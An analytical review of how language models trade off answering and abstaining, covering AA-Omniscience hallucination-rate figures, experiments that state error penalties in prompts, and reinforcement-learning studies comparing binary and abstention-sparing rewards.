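A model can have a low AA rate and still get most of the questions it answers wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate of the four models from November 2025, but it also has the lowest selective accuracy, about 42%, meaning it got more questions wrong than right. Its rate is low because it left far more questions unanswered than it got wrong. The extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that had the lowest rate of all, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44.

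The two models from November 2026 differed widely in how often they answered the same questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than Claude Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. As with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, we can't tell which model judges its own answers better, because their coverage differs.

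### The 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon

Voss (2026) reports a much lower figure for Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributing the 4.2% to AA-Omniscience v1.1 and calling it the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis itself lists Carbon at 11% and a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%.

Voss probably attached Argon's figure to Carbon. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46. With an AA rate of 4%, that puts its accuracy below 49%, which is compatible with Voss's cut-off of 45%. Somebody may instead have computed Carbon's errors as a share of all questions, which gives between 4% and 5%, but Argon's share would then be lower still. The figure could also have been revised, since Voss cites an update of 7 November, a few days after Artificial Analysis listed the 11%, but a drop that large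 within a week would be strange.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) makes a related mistake when its headline calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, but not the lowest AA rate. Artificial Analysis's own summaries also need some care, since in March 2026 it listed Claude 4.1 Opus with an AA rate of 0%, while its launch results imply 49%.

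### How much the penalty counts

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index: 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the AA rate. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25 earns 7.5 of the 15 points. Replacing one abstention with a right answer adds about 0.05 points, and replacing it with a wrong answer subtracts 0.1. A guess therefore raises this model's expected score only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right, compared with 50% under the net score.

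These few points can decide which model ranks first. Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 on the index by 59 to 58. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and its accuracy is 66% at a slightly lower effort setting. If its accuracy is the same at the top setting, Carbon gains roughly 1.4 points on it from AA-Omniscience. If the whole 15% had rewarded accuracy alone, Carbon would have lost about 1.1 points to Opus 5.5 instead, and Opus 5.5 would probably rank first. So the most visible rankings no longer all favor guessing, although most of this index's weight is still on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

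### Why the results don't establish a cause

GPT-5.5 fits the incentive argument well. It had the highest accuracy of its time and almost never abstained, although it was prompted to abstain when unsure. But part of any link between accuracy and guessing exists because some guesses are right. Models also differ in size, training text and how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy may come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters (weights). Developers rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so leaderboards can't compare models by the incentives used to train them. Jackson and colleagues repeat the explanation from Kalai and colleagues, but their data measure only how much models guess, not why.

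Changes over time are more informative, but the evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, which implies about 53% correct and 40% wrong. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55% right and only about 23% wrong, so Google evidently removed many errors without losing accuracy. By then the Intelligence Index included AA-Omniscience, and this new incentive might explain the improvement. But GPT-5.5 came out after that change and still guessed nearly every time.

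Some models may also guess because they don't notice that they lack the answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes an experiment with 350 short questions from HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany. Models tended to abstain on questions about things the researchers had invented, but they often made up answers about obscure real things, such as artworks in local galleries. The researchers think that fragments of such facts in the training text are enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one. The incentive argument could also explain the difference, because a guess about an artwork can earn a point only if the artwork exists.

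Even comparing models from one company doesn't isolate the effect of abstention scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini behave very differently on SimpleQA, but OpenAI changed many other things between them too.

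## Experiments that tell the model how errors are scored

AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the whole scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the model sees only the question and has to guess how errors are scored. Under an open rubric, a model should answer freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high. Several groups have tested whether models do this without being trained to.

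### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. These penalties correspond to correctness thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions that accompany their code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

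Under the closed rubric, the penalty can't affect what a model writes, so the same answers were scored four times. Under the open rubric, each model had to answer again at each penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the wording. At the 75% threshold, a line after the question tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. At the zero threshold, the line reads "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure", and an abstention counts as incorrect.

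The wording never mentions losing points, but it sets the same threshold as a 3-point penalty.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, called the consistency mitigation. The system asks the model the same question twice and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. This would work in a case from OpenAI's post about the earlier paper, where a chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, all wrong. The check would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

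Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p on each try, and its wrong answers never coincide. If an error loses λ points, a single try scores p − (1 − p)λ on average. With the check, the model answers only if both tries agree, which happens only when both are right, so it scores p² on average. The check therefore helps whenever p is below λ. It helps on every uncertain question if an error loses a point or more, and hurts on every one if errors carry no penalty. If the model's wrong answers are instead always the same, both tries can agree on a wrong answer, and the check helps only when an error loses more than a point.

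The closed-rubric results are consistent with this. The mitigation lowered accuracy for all four models, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, a loss of roughly 430 correct answers over the whole test. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the mitigation. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the mitigation raised the score at every penalty, and even with no penalty Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

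That last gain is a bit odd, because a check that only turns answers into abstentions cannot add correct ones. Some final answers must have differed from the baseline answers, perhaps because of the instruction to guess or just because of resampling. The gain is small, so it is safer to conclude that the mitigation need not reduce accuracy when the system is told the scoring rule than that it makes a model more knowledgeable.

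### What the models did with the threshold

Moon summarizes the frontier results in one line: all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all four scored below a model that always abstains at 75% and 90%. These are the scores without the mitigation. The score at a threshold t is

coverage × (selective accuracy − t) / (1 − t)

so a negative score means that selective accuracy was below the threshold. After reading that they should answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, the models gave answers that were right less than 75% of the time.

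This could be disobedience or overconfidence, and the scores don't show which, because an overconfident model loses points even when it follows the rule.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The clearest argument for stating the rule comes from two smaller OpenAI models. Kalai and colleagues compared them with and without the rule, and the abstention row here is what remains after the other two:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
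| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule unstated: correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Rule unstated: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Rule unstated: abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Rule stated, no penalty: correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |

When the prompt doesn't state the scoring rule, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it makes 56 more errors per hundred questions. A penalty of about a twelfth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt says that abstaining scores zero, GPT-5-mini answers more often and overtakes o4-mini on accuracy. o4-mini hardly changes, because it was already guessing on nearly every question.

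So the closed rubric had been measuring both how much each model knows and how willing it is to guess. The 1.6-point lead that GPT-5-mini gains is small. On a test of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about a point, so it would be reasonable to call the two models equally knowledgeable. It seems clearer that o4-mini's original lead came from guessing.

GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at abstaining on the questions it was likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it gained 5.8 correct answers per hundred questions. If its other answers stayed the same, those came from the 63.2 questions it had previously declined, so it got about 9% of them right, compared with 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer. It had therefore given up few correct answers by abstaining.

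### Heavier penalties, almost no abstention

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got a much bleaker result. They gave 11 frontier models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The penalty was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control had no penalty.

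The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 barely changed either rate. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner were no better, and some models became less accurate at the higher penalties.

Never abstaining is a serious failure only at penalties of 25 and 100. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time still averages 0.4 points per question at a penalty of 5, although it could do better by dropping its weakest answers. At 25 it averages −1.6 and at 100 it averages −9.1, so refusing the whole test would have been better. But a model that took the penalty into account should have changed its behavior somewhere between 1 and 100, and these mostly didn't.

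Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer. The SimpleQA experiment is evidence against such a strong claim, since four frontier models abstained more when the stated threshold went up.

It is less clear why the two differ. The models and prompts both differ. One prompt gives a threshold and tells the model to abstain below it, while the other gives a penalty and leaves the model to work out the threshold. My guess is that the questions matter more, at least because a wrong answer to a SimpleQA question often comes from a missing fact, while a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually follows several steps of working that the model had treated as correct.

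### Other tests of stated stakes

Moon reviews several more tests, with similarly divided results. Wu and colleagues (2025) told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not often enough to maximize their score. They made better decisions about whether to answer when the researchers presented that decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In RiskEval, a 2026 test, models abstained at nearly the same rate across penalties, although applying a threshold afterwards to the models' reported confidence would have raised their scores.

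Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not by the right amount. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. This was too cautious, the opposite of the error on SimpleQA, so models don't always discount the stakes stated in the prompt.

Some test designs make it hard to say what the right response is. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), Kim and Jung removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions without telling the model. Under the scoring described in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 0.5, 1 or 2, and abstaining earned 0. A model should then answer if it is more than about 11%, 20% or 33% sure, depending on the penalty. If three options remain, a model that believes one of them must be right could reasonably guess under the two lower penalties.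 The test therefore depends on the model noticing that no option is correct, which is a different skill from weighing a penalty. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain changed the behavior of the models in this study more than the size of the penalty did.

### A threshold or just a hint to abstain

A rise in abstention under an open rubric looks like obedience, but the model may simply be reacting to the word "abstain". Moon set out to separate the two. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from three stages of post-training, and asked them trivia and questions about people and things of varying fame. Half of the prompts contained only the rule from the SimpleQA experiment. The other half added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The average share of questions on which the models abstained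 was:

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the reply line at the 75% threshold raised abstention by 71 points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point with the line and lowered it by about five points without the line. With the line, abstention was already so high that it could not rise much further, but that does not explain the drop without the line.

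Other wordings at the 75% threshold had large effects too. Stating the rule as a 3-point penalty gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. An invitation to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%.

Moon also checked individual questions for reversals, where a model declines at a low threshold but answers at a higher one. A model that compared a stable q with t would never do this. On average, the models' decisions reversed on 13.5% of questions, and for one version the figure was 40%. Moon does not count each reversal as a failure, because reading a different threshold may change the model's belief itself.

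In another experiment, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, so the model had nothing to estimate. Moon then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The scale gives low scores to models that respond gradually, but a fairly gradual response would still have scored around 0.2.

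When Moon posed the same choice without an actual question or answer, the average rose to 0.18. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did reasonably well even with their own answers in view, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate on real questions by only about three points. Apparently, a model can apply the rule to a number in the prompt without applying it to its own uncertainty.

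The models had at least some information about whether their answers were correct. Moon asked them in a fresh chat whether their own answers were correct, used labelled questions to convert their replies into probabilities, and released an answer only if its probability passed the threshold. This external filter answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right. It answered 17% at the 75% threshold and 4% at the 90% threshold. Unlike the models themselves, it responded to the threshold, because a program applied the cut-off. The conversion to probabilities is the weak point. When Moon calibrated it on trivia questions and used it on the other set, the filter scored worse at the 75% threshold than never answering.

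These models are small, and Moon doesn't extend the findings to frontier models, which may behave differently. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of the four finished small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But the frontier experiment didn't include the controls that would show how much of that increase in abstention came from the number in the prompt. The wording effects Moon found are a good reason to run those controls.

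Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fix the problem by itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on stated confidence targets with versions of the same 4-billion-weight model trained with either a right-or-wrong reward or TruthRL's fixed ternary reward. Across eight tests, the latter two barely changed their abstention or selective accuracy as the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%.

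### Prompts that don't mention stakes

A model that followed an open rubric perfectly would still need someone to write the rubric, and Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely do. Someone who asks for a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer should lose nine times as many points as a correct answer earns, and most people would struggle to pick the number.

A company that builds a product on a model could state the threshold in its standing instructions. The SimpleQA results suggest this would have some effect on a frontier model, but relying on the exact value would be unwise. If larger models share even part of the sensitivity Moon found, a user's harmless request for a short reply could undo much of the caution the company asked for.

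The case for open rubrics in testing is stronger, because it doesn't depend on models following them. A test that states a 3-point penalty and applies it gives fair warning, and a model that doesn't adjust to the penalty gets a negative score. Developers who care about that score have a reason to change the model in training.

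## Training experiments: right-or-wrong rewards against rewards that spare abstention

Small open models allow a cleaner test of rewards than released models do, because researchers can train the same model several times on the same questions, vary the reward, and count the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions each time. Several groups have done this, mostly with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

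### Right-or-wrong rewards remove abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and any other response received 0. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. The UMWP set consists of school-level word problems with something missing or wrong, and SelfAware includes questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

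Song and colleagues call this the "hallucination tax" and report that it can cut the abstention rate by more than 80%. That is a relative drop from a low starting rate, which averaged 20% or less across the tests.

Training with a binary reward also reduced abstention on factual questions. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, its abstention rate, averaged over four question sets, fell from 8.2% to 0.1%. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, both before and after training.

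This follows from how GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. Under a binary reward, an abstention earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is negative if any response in the group is correct and zero if none is. Wrong answers have the same advantages, but they presumably persist because they share most of their steps with the correct answers that training makes more likely.

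### Adding problems that have no answer

Song and colleagues' remedy keeps the binary reward but changes the questions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems to make them unanswerable. For example, a problem about subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites by hand and accepted 87% of them.

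These problems replaced 10% of the training set. On them, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. On solvable problems nothing changed, so an abstention there still earned nothing. The table compares standard training with the 10% mixture:

| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
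| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the four models abstained far more than they had before any training. The smallest model needed a larger share. Averaged over the tests, it abstained on about 15% of the unanswerable questions when the share was 10%, but on about 90% when it was 30%.

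The losses on solvable problems were mostly five points or fewer. They appear larger on AMC 23, a high-school competition, but it has only 40 questions, so each one counts for 2.5 points. The 1.5B model lost 10 points there, but caution probably doesn't explain that loss, because the model abstained on at most 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

Song and colleagues report only accuracy for the solvable problems, so coverage can't be calculated for this study. Accuracy measures the correct answers lost but doesn't show how many problems the models stopped attempting.

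Their reward does give a reason to abstain on some of them. Suppose a model can't tell broken problems from sound ones, a share u of the training problems is broken, and the model would solve a given problem with probability p if it were sound. Answering earns (1 − u) × p on average and abstaining earns u, so abstaining is better when p is below u/(1 − u). This cut-off is about 11% when u is 10%, and 43% when u is 30%. When u is 50%, the cut-off reaches 100%, so a model should always abstain.

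Real models can partly distinguish broken problems from solvable ones, so the effect is milder. With half of the training problems broken, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53%.

Song and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they take the gain on SelfAware, which has nothing to do with mathematics, as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. A model asked where all aliens are located can abstain by noticing that the question is defective, since nobody knows the answer. But a question about a stranger's birthday does have an answer, and this reward still favors guessing on questions like that.

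### Giving abstention its own reward

A third reward level removes the need to label questions as answerable or not. Godin, Kumar and Mittal tried this before modern chatbots in *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019). Their system answered questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that connect people, places and things. If the graph had no direct link between France and its capital, the system could go from France to its president and then to the city he lives in.

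The researchers added a "no answer" option at every point in the network. When this option earned the same reward as a correct answer, the system chose it every time, so they set the rewards at 10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong answer.

On FB15k-237, a public set of such questions, the system trained with the usual binary reward answered every question and got 24.75% right. The system trained with the ternary reward answered 58.5% of the questions and got 23.45% of all questions right. Per hundred questions, it gave 1.3 fewer correct answers and about 40 fewer wrong ones. If the first system had skipped questions at random to answer the same share, it would have lost about 10 correct answers per hundred. On a second set, from Amazon's Alexa, the ternary system answered 40% of the questions and gave 1.1 fewer correct answers per hundred than the binary one.

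These are very good trades, partly because a system that is wrong three times in four has many errors to remove. But the system abstained more often than the threshold rule predicts. A penalty of 0.1 and a prize of 10 put the threshold at about a 1% chance of being correct, yet the system declined more than 40% of the questions. When Godin and colleagues cut the prize to 0.625, the threshold rose only to about 14%, and the system answered almost nothing. It may have learned that abstaining was safe before it learned to find answers.

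Wei and colleagues applied the idea to language models in TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention therefore gets the higher reward, whereas the binary reward gives both the same.

Adding a correct answer doesn't necessarily reverse this. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25. The advantages are about +1.51 for the correct answer, +0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to a sample. Wei and colleagues say that every group with a correct answer penalizes abstention, which is slightly too broad.

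The training records show that, as expected, abstention became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer.

### What TruthRL gained and lost

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). They did this both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, graded the answers. Their truthfulness score is the same as the net score.

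The table gives averages over the four sets as percentages of all questions. The abstention column is 100 minus the correct and wrong percentages.

| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | −38.7 |
| | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | −42.0 |
| | Ternary reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 5.7 |
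| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 |
| | Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | −7.9 |
| | Binary reward | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | −2.3 |
| | Ternary reward | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
| | Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
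| | Ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

The binary reward gave the highest accuracy in all four cases. Models trained with the ternary reward gave 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than models trained with the binary reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have lost 18 to 22 correct answers, so the ternary models abstained mostly on questions the binary models got wrong.

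Some of the ternary model's new abstentions replaced answers that the binary model got right. Assuming the two models know the same things, which is only roughly true, the binary model was right on 12% to 22% of the questions that the ternary model newly declined. Answering earns more reward than abstaining only when accuracy is above 50%, so on average the ternary model gained reward by declining these questions.

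The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. TruthRL reports in its abstract that hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and truthfulness rose from 5.3% to 37.2%, comparing Llama before and after training on CRAG with documents. Its conclusion claims gains of 43.4 and 40.1 points, but these are relative to a version trained on answer keys with ordinary supervised learning. Both comparisons change more than the reward. On average, switching from the binary to the ternary reward raised truthfulness by 21.1 points and lowered hallucinations by 28.9 points for Llama with documents.

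The average also hides weak results on MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked facts. There, the ternary reward cut Llama's accuracy with documents from 26.1% to 15.0%. Qwen's accuracy without documents fell from 13.2% to 3.6%, and it answered only about 9% of the questions. Truthfulness stayed slightly below zero for both models in both settings, so a model that always abstained would have scored a little better.

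Supervised training on abstention did worse than TruthRL. For R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and set the target answer to "I don't know" where none was correct. After this training, Qwen without documents got 9.8% of questions right and 11.3% wrong. TruthRL got a similar share wrong, 12.9%, but nearly twice as many right. Rewarding TruthRL for abstaining on the questions labelled this way lowered its truthfulness on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues think the labels go out of date as the model learns.

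TruthRL also improved larger models, but by less. On CRAG with documents, truthfulness rose by 25.5 points for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and by 10.9 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. These models have no binary-reward version to compare with, so how much coverage TruthRL loses at that size is unknown.

The reward also depends on the grader. When a simple rule-based program replaced the grading model, truthfulness fell to −3.6 with a hallucination rate of 3.6%, which means the model gave no correct answers and abstained about 96% of the time. The program probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so answering rarely earned a reward.

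### Changing the reward for abstaining

TruthRL's 0 for an abstention is a choice, and Wei and colleagues tested two others on CRAG with Llama. The accuracy figures follow from their other numbers:

| Abstention reward | Correctness threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
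| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their truthfulness score subtracts one point per error, and 0 is the reward that matches that penalty. If the score subtracts three points per error, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 3.1 and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6. The reward should depend on how much an error matters to the user.

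Moving from −0.5 to 0 is still clearly worthwhile, since it removes 7.5 wrong answers and loses 1.1 correct ones. Moving from 0 to +0.5 removes 3.6 wrong answers but loses 6.1 correct ones.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the same quantity for two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exams with four options, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

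| Abstention reward | Correctness threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of this. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so at a 25% threshold abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. At 65%, a model that is right less than half the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on everything, as Granite did. Qwen was right about two times in three, so more of its answers were worth giving.

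Jha and colleagues say that moderate abstention rewards cut errors "without severe accuracy degradation" on multiple-choice questions. They count rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 as moderate, which includes the setting where Granite stopped answering altogether. Qwen trained with a reward of 0.3 gave 17 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the untrained model, so about half of its new abstentions replaced correct answers.

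No trained version of Qwen had a higher net score than the untrained one, which scored 38. The version trained with an abstention reward of 0.3 also scored about 38, and the others scored between 21 and 29. The 0.3 version scores highest when errors are penalized more heavily, as expected, because its reward corresponds to an error penalty of about 1.9. But the test had only around 100 questions, so a gap of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance.

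On open-ended mathematics, the reward for abstaining had no effect by itself. Before training, Granite abstained on about 3 in 10,000 problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the sampled responses, and with eight responses per problem, about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

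Jha and colleagues then taught the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, using supervised examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points in accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. Compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The two runs used slightly different abstention rewards, but the supervised step probably caused most of the drop in correct answers.

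### A separate model for each error penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues found that frontier models hardly reacted to a penalty in the prompt, then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. They trained a new model for each value of λ, using a variant of GRPO.

One set of runs trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The prompt stated the reward in both training and testing. The test used 2,538 problems, with 16 responses to each. The last column here, calculated by comparing each row with the first, is the share of new abstentions that replaced a correct answer, assuming training changed nothing else.

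| λ | Correctness threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Selective accuracy | New abstentions that replaced a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4% | 33% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0% | 52% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8% | 75% |

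A penalty of 1 looks very effective, with errors down 5.2 points and correct answers down only 0.9. About 1.4 points of the drop in errors come from fewer malformed replies, which the scoring counts as wrong. Even so, most of the abstentions replaced real errors.

At a penalty of 10, the model gave up 25.6 correct answers per hundred problems to avoid 8.7 wrong ones. Abstaining at random on as many problems would have lost about 30 correct answers, so by that measure the model chose when to abstain only slightly better than chance. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the model was right on 88% of the problems to begin with, and under a 91% threshold it should decline many answers that are probably right.

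The changes between rows fit the threshold rule fairly well. From λ = 5 to λ = 10, the model dropped 19.0 correct answers and 2.5 wrong ones, so about 88% of the dropped answers were correct. Under the rule, a model should drop the answers whose probability of being correct is between 83% and 91%. The step from 2 to 5 also roughly fits, since 83% of the dropped answers were correct and the rule's range is 67% to 83%. The step from 1 to 2 doesn't fit, since 90% of the few answers dropped were correct.

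These are separate training runs, so small differences between neighboring results mean little. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored every model at every penalty. The model trained with λ = 1 was best at penalties of 1 and 2, the model trained with λ = 2 was best at 5, and the one trained with λ = 5 was never best. They used reward on these same test problems to choose which version of each model to report, which slightly inflates all of the results.

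A single model that adjusted to a penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient than five separate models. The researchers trained one by drawing the penalty λ at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. Training with random penalties had mostly taught the model to respond to the average penalty.

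### Abstaining on problems the model could solve

The other set of runs used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles and sorted the test puzzles into easy and hard. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 84% right. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. Models with penalties from 1 to 5 abstained on about 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

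The λ = 10 model still abstained on puzzles it could solve. Mohamadi and colleagues list examples that the λ = 0 model solved in 86% to 100% of attempts and on which the λ = 10 model abstained in 69% to 100%. In one of them, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model but stopped one step before the solution.

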